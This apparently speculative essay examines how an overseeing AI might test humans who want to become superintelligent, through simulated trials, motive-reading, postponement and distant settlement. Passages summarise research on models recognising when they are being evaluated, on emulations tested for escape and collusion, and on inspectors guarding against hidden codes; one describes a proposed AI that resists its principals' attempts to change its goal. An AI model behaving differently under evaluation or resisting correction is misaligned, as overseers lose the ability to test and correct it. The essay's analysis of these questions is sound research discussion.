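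Harmlessness is the least demanding standard, and the easiest to observe because it concerns what people do. It may be enough while the AI can still stop the person it is assessing. Once the AI can't, whether she harms anyone depends on what she wants, so the AI has to know something about her values too. The AI also has to specify how much power it is assessing her for, since someone who is safe with ten times her present abilities may not be safe with a thousand times.

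### A strong examiner and a weak candidate

People who test an advanced AI worry that it will outwit them. In a secured world, the AI would be the examiner, and it would be far more capable than the woman it was testing, at least at first. It could probably predict much of what she would do and notice things that no human examiner would, so she would have almost no chance of deceiving it.

The AI's advantage shrinks as she grows. If ability could be measured on a single scale and the AI started out a million times as capable as she was, it would be only a thousand times as capable after she had grown a thousandfold, and they would be level after she had grown a millionfold. The AI would therefore know most about her when she was least dangerous. It could keep its lead by growing too, but then she would never become its equal. For her to become its equal, the AI must at some point approve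 a mind that it won't be able to overrule afterwards, using evidence from when she was weaker.

Everyone else would have to trust the AI about the result. If the AI follows instructions, its Principal would receive a verdict on the woman that he could not check, and would then decide what to do.

### Past conduct

The easiest evidence to get is how someone has already lived. The AI might have centuries of records, and could find out whether a person kept promises when doing so was against her interests and how she treated people who could do nothing for her. That would rule out many bad candidates. But the records would only cover how she acted with ordinary human powers, and people may act differently with far greater ones.

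In a secured world, a good record would also be weaker evidence that a person is safe to make powerful. If nobody can get away with a serious crime, few people will attempt one, and someone who would have been a tyrant in the twentieth century may live peacefully for three hundred years.

A good record is even weaker evidence when people know it can be rewarded. If two hundred years of kindness entitled a person to a superhuman mind, people who wanted power would be kind for that long to get it. The AI could rely on conduct from before it announced the rule, but that would work only for people who were alive then.

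### Reading motives

Shulman, in his paper on superorganisms, suggests a more direct method. An emulated brain is software, so an examiner can watch it run. He thinks this, combined with exhaustive psychological testing, could show clearly where an emulation's loyalties lie. Shulman was describing a way to produce trustworthy workers, but the same method could be used on a candidate for growth. An AI that understood brains well enough might see the woman begin to form a plan against it, or see that she no longer loved her daughter, though she said she did.

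How well this would work depends on how a mind stores its values. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson reports Shulman's view that even a very large mind could keep its values in a small file, though working out how to achieve them might take a lot of computation. If people had such a file, the AI could save the woman's before she grew and compare it with the one she had afterwards. But nobody has found anything like it in a brain, and what a person wants seems to depend on her memories, habits and moods, and on the company she keeps.

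Some of what the AI needs to know may not exist yet. If the woman has never wondered whether a new kind of mind could matter more than ten billion ordinary people, she may have no settled attitude for the AI to read. She would form one when the question arose, using a mind she didn't have when the AI examined her.

Even a very accurate test would let some dangerous people through. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people apply and one in a thousand is dangerous. The test catches 99% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 1% of the others. It would then reject 9,900 dangerous people and approve 100. It would also reject 99,900 harmless people, so only about 9% of those rejected would be dangerous. These results might be acceptable in screening for a disease, but here they would allow a hundred dangerous people to become superintelligent. A stricter test would probably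 reject many more harmless people.

### Copies in simulated worlds

The AI could also test what the woman would do if she thought she had power. It could copy her, make the copy more intelligent and place it in a simulated world where the AI's defences seem to have a flaw. If the copy used the flaw to seize control, the AI would have evidence that the original might do the same, without having endangered anyone outside the simulation.

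In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad imagine a programme of this kind. A company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Its engineers often trick her into believing that she has escaped into the real world, where she seems able to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change. Later they run many copies of her together to see whether the copies would conspire.

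Trials like these could reveal a weakness that reading her motives would miss, because she might not know about it herself. But a simulation can include only situations that its designers thought of. To deceive the copy, the AI would also have to build a world in which the copy could find no mistakes. This might be easy if the copy were ten times as intelligent as a human, but impossible if it were nearly as intelligent as the AI.

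Candidates may also behave well because they know someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked AI models to judge which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Humans would do so about 92% of the time, which suggests that human candidates may be even harder to test without their noticing.

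The woman would have another clue that she was in a trial, because every copy of her would remember applying to grow. If the AI runs a billion trials and only one real release, a copy who finds she can defeat the AI should conclude that she is almost certainly in a trial. A would-be tyrant who reasoned this way would behave well and pass. The same doubt might restrain her after a real release, but only until she learned to tell it from a trial, which might not take a superintelligence long.

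### Thirty billion trials

Even if the trials worked perfectly, the AI would need a great many of them. Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same chance p of ending in disaster. The chance of n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if the AI has run n trials and seen no disaster, it can be 95% confident that p is no more than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

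Ten billion people might eventually ask to become superintelligent. For each number of trials without a failure, the table shows the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, and how many of the ten billion would be dangerous at that rate.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Dangerous people in ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 million |
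| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30,000 |
| 30 billion | 1 in ten billion | 1 |

Even thirty billion trials might not be enough. If each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-billion chance of becoming dangerous, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Reducing that to 1% would require a failure rate of one in a trillion, and establishing that rate would take three trillion trials without a failure. These figures assume that the examiner relies on trials alone. An AI that also understood why people become dangerous would need fewer, just as engineers don't have to build a million bridges to trust a design.

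There aren't thirty billion people to test, so most of the trials would have to use copies, and copies of one person are not independent. They have the same upbringing, the same blind spots and the same opinions about what would justify breaking a promise. If one of them would betray the AI on hearing a certain argument, they probably all would. If the simulation never includes that argument, all thirty billion will pass and the AI won't learn that the argument could turn them against it.

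Survey researchers have a formula for how much this sort of similarity matters. If the results of n trials have an average correlation of r, they give about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent trials. With a correlation of only 0.01, thirty billion trials give about as much information as a hundred independent ones. By the rule of three, a hundred independent trials without a failure can't exclude a failure rate of 3%. The formula is only a rough guide for very rare events, but it shows why adding copies soon stops helping.

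Testing different people would reduce the correlation without solving the problem of unfamiliar conditions. A thousand bridges of different designs could stand through a million calm days and still fall in their first earthquake. The AI could vary the simulated conditions as widely as it liked, but it most needs to know how the candidate would act when they are stronger than the AI and know it.

### What the copies would go through

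If a mind a thousand times larger than a human's used a thousand times the power of a human brain, thirty billion such minds would draw 6 × 10^14 watts. That is about 3% of one person's share if ten billion people split half the Sun's output, so energy would not be the main obstacle. The harder question is whether the AI may do this to thirty billion conscious beings.

In Bradley and Saad's story, one stage of Emma's training takes about ten million years of her subjective time, which pass in just under two years outside. Her copies then go through about ten billion more years. Thirty billion trials lasting a year each would total about three times as many years as the copies go through. If only one trial in a hundred were miserable, that would still be 300 million years of misery.

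Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind gravely wrongs Emma. In the story, the evidence suggests that she is conscious, and her mental abilities match or exceed a normal adult's, yet the engineers systematically deceive her and delete her memories. They also make her stressed and afraid whenever she has thoughts they don't want, until she stops having them, and give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings, and that people should delay doing so until they have resolved the ethical problems. They don't claim that it could never be done decently.

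Unlike Emma, the woman asked for this. She could agree to the tests beforehand, including the deception, and each copy would remember agreeing. But volunteers in a drug trial can leave whenever they want. A copy that has spent a year in a simulated war may want to stop, and if the AI always offered her that choice, the offer would reveal that the war was a test. If the AI didn't offer, it would be holding her to a promise she might have excellent reasons to regret.

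It isn't clear what should happen to the copies afterwards. Deleting one that has brought up a child in the simulation would be a serious loss to the copy, and to the child too if the child was conscious. The AI has enough energy to let the copies that passed keep living. It could hardly release the ones that tried to take over the world, even though they did so only because it had arranged the opportunity.

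Perhaps the AI could avoid the problem by predicting what a copy would do without running one. Nobody knows whether that is possible, because a computation detailed enough to predict such a complicated mind reliably might itself have to be a conscious mind.

### Trusting a mind you can't predict

The AI could skip many of the simulated trials if the woman became more intelligent in small steps and a saved copy of her earlier self judged each one. The copy would notice sudden changes, such as a new coldness towards her daughter, but eventually it wouldn't be able to follow her reasons.

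Researchers working on self-improving machines have met the same difficulty. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, introduces a paper by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. The paper starts from the "Vingean principle", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. This is the principle that an agent able to predict in detail what a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to approve the successor on more general grounds, without knowing what it will do.

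That is often possible. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky uses the example of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its builders couldn't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it did. But they could still expect it to try to win. The woman is a harder case. Chess has a precise goal, which the builders put into the program, but her earlier self may be sure that she will try to be kind without knowing what she will count as kindness.

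She couldn't examine herself completely either. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that traditional theories of rational action treat an agent as separate from the world and able to model it in every detail. A real agent is part of the world, so its models have to fit inside that world and it has to reason about itself too. However large the woman's mind became, it couldn't contain a complete picture of itself and still have room for anything else. She would have to rely on a simplified picture, which might leave out whatever had gone wrong.

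Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for a rigorous solution in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered a machine that acts only when it has a formal proof that the action is safe. The natural argument that it can safely build a successor with the same rule is that the successor will do only what it has proved safe, and that whatever it has proved safe really is safe.

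A theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks the last part of that argument. It applies to any system of proof powerful enough to do ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove anything, even that 1 equals 2. A mind that wants to grow needs to trust a stronger system of reasoning, but *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that, because of this theorem, a machine can fully trust only successors whose system is strictly weaker than its own.

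People don't act on formal proofs, and the same article argues that formal logic alone is a poor model of how real agents reason. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason in probabilities. The paper defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance, and sketches proofs that certain agents would trust their own future selves.

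One of these agents decides in advance what it will do in every possible situation. It never has a positive reason to modify itself, because any plan that includes self-modification has an alternative that leads to the same outward behaviour without it. The proof assumes that only outward behaviour affects how well the agent does. But as Demski and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that has already decided everything never has to trust a wiser successor. Their first proof for an agent that decides as it goes along has to assume that it never undermines itself, for example by choosing badly now because it expects to choose badly later. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and try to replace it with weaker ones.

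The woman might be able to use a complete theory of this kind to judge whether her present self should trust her future self. Her neighbours couldn't use it to judge whether they should trust her future self too, since a tyrant who is perfectly content with the man he will become also trusts himself in this sense.

The number of steps matters too. Suppose she reaches her full size through a billion small changes. To keep the total risk of going wrong below 1%, the average risk per change has to be below one in a hundred billion. Defenders of the research on formal proof doubt that ordinary judgement could ever provide that much confidence, even in a mind that grew wiser along the way. Critics answer that an agent can restrict itself to changes that are easy to check, as programmers do when they need to verify software. That seems right for the early changes but is less convincing for the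 later ones, since a mind that nobody understood at the start would be choosing among designs that nobody could have imagined then.

### Groups that check one another

Several people could become more intelligent together and watch each other. If one noticed an alarming change in herself, the others could tell her whether it was happening to all of them or only to her.

Shulman describes how such a group might work among emulations that don't trust each other. In his example, two hostile countries set up joint teams to enforce a treaty. Each team includes copies from both sides and runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Every member can see the same information, and each has its own way to warn the outside world. Their messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them. The program regularly returns the members to saved states, so they can't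 take secrets back to their own side or gradually change their loyalties.

Part of this could be adapted to people who grow. Resetting them would undo their growth, but a fixed group of inspectors could stay at one level and be reset while the others grew. The inspectors would fall further behind the people they were inspecting.

How much a group adds depends on how different its members are. If three people each miss one serious fault in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a fault only once in a million. If they share the same blind spots, all three will miss a fault about as often as one person would. Members who used the same method of growth, came from the same culture and liked each other would probably share many blind spots. Shulman's teams are useful because their members are rivals, so the AI should perhaps put people who dislike each other in the same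 group.

Even rivals would have little reason to report a change that suited everyone who had become superintelligent, so people who stayed human would still need the overseeing AI to carry out inspections on their behalf.

### Judges who stay in familiar surroundings

All these methods rely on someone's judgement of what a good result would be, and rapid growth might corrupt the judges along with the candidates. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai writes that the danger of aligned AIs unintentionally corrupting people's values helped motivate what he calls a hybrid approach.

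Dai's idea is to make an AI's final goal whatever a group of idealised humans would come to value after long reflection. An idealised human might be an upload who lives in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company. Nobody there can manipulate her or force her to deal with strange situations before she is ready. She can still seek out new experiences once she has worked out how to have them safely.

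Working out what the idealised people would say would take far too much computing power at the start, so the AI would begin by learning from actual people, as the best available guide. If the actual people became corrupted, it could later stop relying on them and work out the answer directly from its final goal. Until then it would have to resist any attempt by actual people to change that goal, because they might already be corrupt in ways it couldn't detect. A Principal used to giving orders might find this hard to accept.

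When the woman asked to take her next step, the AI could apply the same idea by asking what the idealised humans would think of what she had become. They would be better judges than the woman herself or her neighbours, who might be afraid of her. The AI could also ask a group of them instead of relying on the one earlier self she had saved, who might be too attached to her old life to be fair.

One of Dai's readers said he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people thinking about it from a distance. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable method of interrogation until he tried it. Another reader replied that idealised humans could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement, and the first accepted this. The reply works less well for increasing intelligence, because an idealised human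 would have to become superintelligent to find out what it is like to have a mind a thousand times larger. Somebody would then have to check that she was safe.

Another objection is that idealised humans might guess that they were in a simulation and behave differently. They might also favour their own interests over those of the people outside. If the AI could only predict what they would say, without running full emulations, its predictions might be worse than real people's judgements.

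Dai's proposal offers a way to judge candidates but not to produce a safe one. As another commenter pointed out, idealised humans have the same weaknesses as everyone else and behave better largely because of their environment. If one of them left to become a superintelligence, the AI would only have evidence that she had been wise and kind in a place designed to keep her that way.

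## Should human growth be postponed?

The overseeing AI could tell the woman and everyone else to wait until somebody understood the dangers of growth better. The best-known proposals for waiting are about other decisions, such as whether to build a superintelligence or settle distant galaxies, but postponing growth would raise many of the same problems.

### A nanny for two hundred years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to postpone the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or direct events. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argues that nobody can halt technology, that ever smaller groups can use it to do ever more damage, and that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would stay friendly as it improved itself. He suggests building a less ambitious AI in the meantime, about as far above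 humans as humans are above apes. It would control a huge number of robots and the factories that make them, and have access to worldwide surveillance.

Its builders would give it these goals:

- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, housing and computers.
- Prevent anyone from developing technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.
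- Avoid changing its own goals, or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- Avoid doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
- Listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.
- Hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel doesn't say what the Nanny would do about a person who was becoming superintelligent, but the second goal would presumably require it to stop her.

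He chose 200 years for convenience. If nobody had solved the hard problems by then, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better rule for when it should give up power. If they solved the problems in twenty years, they would have to wait another 180, which he thinks would be no great hardship because they would be alive and enjoying themselves. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it is too late to undo it.

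The abstract of his later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), mentions another possible design, which would prevent the Singularity "eternally". The two designs might not differ much in practice, since people could keep relaunching a 200-year Nanny forever.

### If alignment is already solved

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at MIRI, objected that a safe Nanny would be almost as hard to build as a fully aligned AI. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, they thought it would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. For example, an AI with a robot army and a slightly wrong idea of "involuntary death" might lock everybody indoors to prevent it. Goertzel admits he has no perfect way to specify the Nanny's goals. He relies on instructing it to accept correction when it has misunderstood them, and concedes that it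 might misunderstand that instruction too.

This is a strong objection to building a Nanny as a stopgap, but it hardly matters in a secured world, where somebody has already solved those problems. But Goertzel's main reason for delay also disappears, since he wanted time to work out how to build a friendly superintelligence. Postponing growth needs a different reason, such as that nobody yet knows how to enlarge a person's mind without damaging her values.

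The wait might also be shorter than he imagined, because an overseeing AI could do all the research, whereas his Nanny would leave much of it to humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. At that rate, two centuries of brain research might take about a decade. People would probably need longer to decide what they thought of the results, because they would still read and argue at human speed.

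*First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes making an uploaded person the Nanny, who would be less alien than an invented mind. This would be an odd way to postpone human growth, because it would require giving one person enormous power to delay everyone else's growth.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a delay for a different purpose. They think people should spend a long time working out what is valuable once civilisation is safe, before doing anything irreversible on a vast scale. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes several suggestions for how long this should last. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)", Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million.

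The argument for such a long wait is that present values may be badly wrong. One commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the criticism, says that launching a superintelligence with humanity's values as of 2025 could be a catastrophe, judged by the values people would later have. Making people superintelligent with their present values could be a catastrophe for the same reason.

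Hanson objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government. Many people living in a society where almost nothing changed except the philosophical debate would also come to see that society as ideal. If ending the postponement required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and it might go on forever.

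Some readers replied that people could cope. Societies changed very slowly for most of human history, so we may be well adapted to a static world. This seems to support Hanson's worry as much as it answers it, since people who adapted easily might never want the reflection to end. Another reader thought that the long reflection could allow many changes that were hard to reverse, as long as they could be reversed in principle. The reply was that, with unlimited resources, it isn't clear that anything except extinction is irreversible.

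Hanson's criticism applies less strongly to delaying only human growth. The overseeing AI already has the powers of a world government, and it would hold back one kind of change instead of nearly all kinds. Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. His points about people getting used to a delay and about vetoes still apply.

The AI would also need to define what it was postponing. One reader doubted that a society could fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anything that let people live past 120. Similarly, a drug that restores a patient's memory might also improve a healthy person's. A strict rule against growth could deny people medicine, while a lenient one could let them grow through a series of treatments.

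### What people would want if they had grown

The AI could use the delay to work out what people would think of growth if they were wiser. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the full version of his rule that an extremely advanced AI should do what idealised people would agree on wanting. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Someone who knew this and handed him box A would be doing what he asked without giving him what he wanted.

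Yudkowsky would have the AI work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. Thinking faster includes having more neurons, so the AI would partly be predicting what people would decide after they had grown. It could also predict whether they would regret growing before anyone took the risk.

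The further a prediction gets from a person's present views, the less Yudkowsky trusts it as a reason to do something. He says that if our unimaginably advanced future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. So the AI should give less weight to the woman's imagined future self telling her to go ahead than to that same self screaming at her to stop.

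Yudkowsky also wants more agreement before the AI rules out a wide range of futures than before it rules out a narrow one, which counts against delaying growth indefinitely. A fairly weak warning could justify banning one ruinous change to the brain, but a ban on all growth would need much broader support. He was already revising these rules when he published the paper, so they are better read as a sketch than a settled design.

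Yudkowsky hoped CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". As people became wiser, their decisions would come to match the AI's predictions of what they would want, and their direct votes would gradually take over. There would be no deadline, but the AI's predictions would determine when people were wise enough to vote.

The method could go badly wrong. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people's extrapolated selves would care about fairness. The other 80% might then let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. As a safeguard, he suggests programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. But he says something about a better future is guaranteed to horrify us, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified people in 1800. The Last Judge might therefore reject a good outcome because it was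 unfamiliar.

As with the simulated trials, predicting an enlarged mind in detail might mean creating one, which is what the AI was supposed to postpone. Yudkowsky thinks predictions about humanity as a whole might need less detail. Those predictions could be enough to decide a general policy on growth, though they would help little in deciding whether this particular woman should grow.

### What a delay costs

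Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has 10^13 stars, so if each supported ten billion people, 10^23 people could be alive at once. Computers powered by the stars could run far more human minds. If the computers around each star performed 10^42 operations per second and a human mind needed 10^17, each star could support 10^25 minds. On these assumptions, humanity loses about 10^38 lives for every century of delay.

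Despite this apparent argument for hurrying, Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would waste only a small part of a future that a disaster could destroy entirely. He calculates that reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord instead measures the loss from delay by the galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of our reach. He estimates that each year of delay loses about one five-billionth of the galaxies we could still reach. The overseeing AI could avoid much of this small loss by sending machines to claim galaxies while people waited at home.

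Bostrom's huge numbers depend on counting people who might never exist. In today's world, someone who cares only about people already alive has a strong reason to hurry, because many of them will die of old age before better technology arrives. That reason disappears in a secured world, but people could still die in accidents, and over a long enough delay most would. The table uses Ord's rate for the galaxies and assumes that each person has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident every year, an invented figure hundreds of times lower than the present rate in rich countries.

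| Length of delay | Reachable galaxies lost | People who die waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 63 in 100 |

People who survived would also miss whatever they could have experienced with larger minds. Two centuries would be a small part of a million-year life, though it might not feel small to someone who had been looking forward to growing. Waiting also wouldn't preserve people as they were. Even without enhancement, their links to their earlier selves would fade over thousands of years, and the woman might forget why she had wanted to grow.

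A delay of a few centuries therefore seems worthwhile if it makes a disaster even slightly less likely, but a million-year delay is much harder to justify to the people now alive, most of whom would never get what they were waiting for. The benefits of waiting would also shrink over time, because the AI would probably learn a great deal in the first few decades but might eventually have little left to learn without letting somebody grow.

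### Who is wise enough to decide?

The forum entry *Long reflection* describes an objection that the long reflection is circular. Making the world safe enough for it may involve irreversible decisions about global governance and cognitive enhancement, which people were supposed to leave until the reflection itself. Postponing growth has a similar problem, because judging wisely whether anyone should grow may require a mind that has already grown.

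*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans aren't ready for extremely powerful technology because they have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and are bad at noticing these flaws. The last flaw is a particular problem for postponing growth, because people who overestimate their own wisdom are likely to end the delay too soon.

Yudkowsky suggests that a person start by asking what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, because asking what she would count as wisdom if she were wiser assumes its own answer. The self who answers can then be the starting point for the next question, and so on. This avoids the circularity, but, as with growing in small steps, she could approve of each step and still end up somewhere she would have hated at the outset. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting rules might lead to different final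 views, and doesn't mind as long as the result is a good place to live.

The overseeing AI is already a much larger mind, so it might tell people whether growth would be wise. They would then need to trust it instead of being wise themselves. That wouldn't satisfy people who wanted to grow so that they could check what the AI told them.

Modest enhancement might help. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) quotes a definition of the long reflection from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford that allows for "improved cognitive ability" while people reflect. The AI could raise volunteers to the level of the cleverest humans who have ever lived and stop there. The volunteers could then follow longer explanations from the AI and catch more of its mistakes. We know something about how people that clever behave, because some have existed, and the AI could still easily restrain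 anyone who became dangerous.

But they might not agree about what is good. Philosophers are mostly clever and have spent years thinking about such questions, yet in the 2009 survey mentioned earlier, 26% favoured an ethics based on duties, 24% on consequences and 18% on virtues, while the rest chose something else. People who had enjoyed a modest enhancement might also be biased towards a larger one. Modest enhancement would probably lead to a better decision, but even a genius is far closer to an ordinary person than to a mind a thousand times larger, so she would still have to decide without knowing what such a mind is like, and guess what it would care about.

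### A date, a test or a vote

A delay could end on a fixed date, as Goertzel's was meant to. People would know how long they had to wait, and nobody could end the delay early by persuading a judge that humanity was ready. But the date would not depend on what anyone had learned in the meantime. If the AI discovered the day before that every known method of growth drove people mad, it would still have to let them go ahead. The AI's makers could let it postpone the date, but it might then keep postponing it forever.

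A test would tie the end of the delay to evidence. The AI might lift the ban once it had a method that preserved people's values as they grew. Checking each applicant would be a separate problem. The test could measure the wrong thing and pass a dangerous method. It could also be impossible to pass. If it required proof of how minds a thousand times larger behave, and nobody could get that proof without creating such a mind, the delay would be permanent. The delay could also become permanent if the AI added a new requirement whenever it identified a new danger.

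A vote would give people more control, but its results would depend heavily on the rules. A rule requiring unanimity would keep the ban in place as long as anyone objected, and even if 99% of ten billion voters wanted to allow growth, a hundred million would still object. A simple majority could allow growth too easily if people vote repeatedly, because a single vote for growth would be final if growth is irreversible. If each annual vote had a 1% chance of passing in a burst of enthusiasm that people later regretted, the chance of this happening within 200 years would be about 87%. Requiring two majorities ten years apart would reduce that risk. Under any of these rules, the overseeing AI could probably sway the result by how it described the choice.

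A combination might work better than any of these alone. Every fifty years, the AI could publish what it had learned, and the ban would then expire unless a majority voted to renew it. No small group could keep the ban in force, and temporary enthusiasm would be less likely to end it than if people voted every year. The ban could still last forever if most people came to prefer a world without superintelligent humans. They might be right, but those who wanted to grow would be a permanent minority with no other country to move to.

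## Could people grow far away, where they endanger no one?

The overseeing AI could give people who want to become superintelligent a distant place to live, such as another star or galaxy. They could become as powerful as they liked there, while everyone who preferred a world without superintelligent humans stayed at home.

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested something similar for genetic change. According to Foresight Institute's *Freeman Dyson on New Species of Humans*, he thought humanity would inevitably split into different groups and that allowing this without restraint would be a disaster. He wanted people to go into space because "one planet is not enough" to explore all the kinds of mind and body that genes make possible. But his new humans would be far weaker than a superintelligence, so they might need only room to live apart.

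A passage that McNeil posted to an internet discussion group about space describes a million species spreading through the galaxy. They would play God "only as local deities and not as lords of the universe". Some would go insane, but "there is safety in numbers". This is reasonable if an insane species can harm only its own neighbourhood, which depends on how far and how fast the harm can travel.

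### How much warning would people get?

Suppose the woman moves to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, becomes a superintelligence and sends an expedition to conquer Earth at 99% of the speed of light. The light from its departure takes 2.5 million years to arrive, and the expedition takes about 2,525,000 years, so people on Earth get about 25,000 years of warning. In general, the warning is d/v − d years, where d is the distance in light years and v is the expedition's speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

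| Where she settles | Distance in light years | Warning at 99% of light speed | Warning at 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.4 | 16 days | 2 minutes |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 25,000 years | 2.5 years |
| Beyond the point of no return | More than about 8.2 billion | Nothing ever arrives | Nothing ever arrives |

Reaching the higher speed takes about 116 times as much energy per kilogram, but that might not deter someone who could draw on a galaxy's worth of stars. Collisions with dust would also be more destructive at that speed, so the fastest practical speed is uncertain.

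Even a settler at another star would be much too close for the Earth to be safe. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that automated machines starting with one square kilometre of solar panels could take the planet Mercury apart in about 31 years and surround the Sun with solar collectors. A settler with a similar star and planet could do the same in the time it took to exchange three or four messages with the Earth. She could also attack without an army, because a 5-kilogram object moving at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as about 650 million tons of TNT.

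Even if the settlers lived in Andromeda, the distance would give us warning of an attack only if somebody noticed the launch. Armstrong and Sandberg's lightest probe with its own rocket weighs 5 kilograms, and they doubt that we would notice even a star in a distant galaxy surrounded by solar collectors. The AI could station a watcher near the settlers, but they might destroy it or make it send reassuring reports.

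### The point of no return

The universe's expansion is speeding up, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. The furthest it can ever get is called the event horizon. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by galaxies' current distances. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph are already beyond it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

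Nobody can move to a galaxy already beyond the horizon, since that would mean outrunning light. But on the same measure, the horizon shrinks over time. If the woman left at almost the speed of light for a galaxy now 8.25 billion light years away, the horizon would have shrunk to that distance by the time she arrived. If she went any further, neither she nor any signal from her could ever return, so nothing she did could affect people on Earth.

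By Ord's equations, she would take almost 12 billion years to get that far. At 99% of light speed, only about 1.7 billion years would pass on board, and an upload could stay switched off throughout. However, she would have to remain harmless until she had passed the point of no return, because a superintelligence halfway there could still turn back.

Closer places would take much longer to become safe. Ord calculates that other groups of galaxies will be out of reach in about 150 billion years. Andromeda will always be within reach, because gravity binds it to the Milky Way and the two will eventually merge.

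The immunity would not cover everyone. If people from Earth had settled other galaxies, the woman could still reach many of those galaxies. From just past the point of no return, she could travel most of the way back and conquer nearly everything between her and the Earth. To be unable ever to affect anything that people from Earth might reach, she would have to start in a galaxy about 33 billion light years away, twice as far as anyone leaving now could ever travel.

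Even the Earth's safety depends on how the universe will expand for the rest of time. Ord assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Measurements agree with this to within about 10%, but he says other possibilities remain open. *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons* notes that a universe that expands forever without a cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy, has no event horizon. In 2025, astronomers using the DESI instrument in Arizona reported hints that dark energy is weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. If dark energy eventually faded away, people the AI had meant to send away forever might be able to come back. They might also be able to come back if a superintelligence found a way to travel faster than light, which known physics rules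 out.

### Dangers that arrive with the news

Some disasters would spread so fast that even people far away would get almost no warning. The usual example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if a small region of it fell into a more stable one, the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether this is possible, or whether anyone could cause it. Cosmic rays have collided at higher energies than any particle accelerator can reach without setting it off, but a superintelligence might create conditions that never occur in nature.

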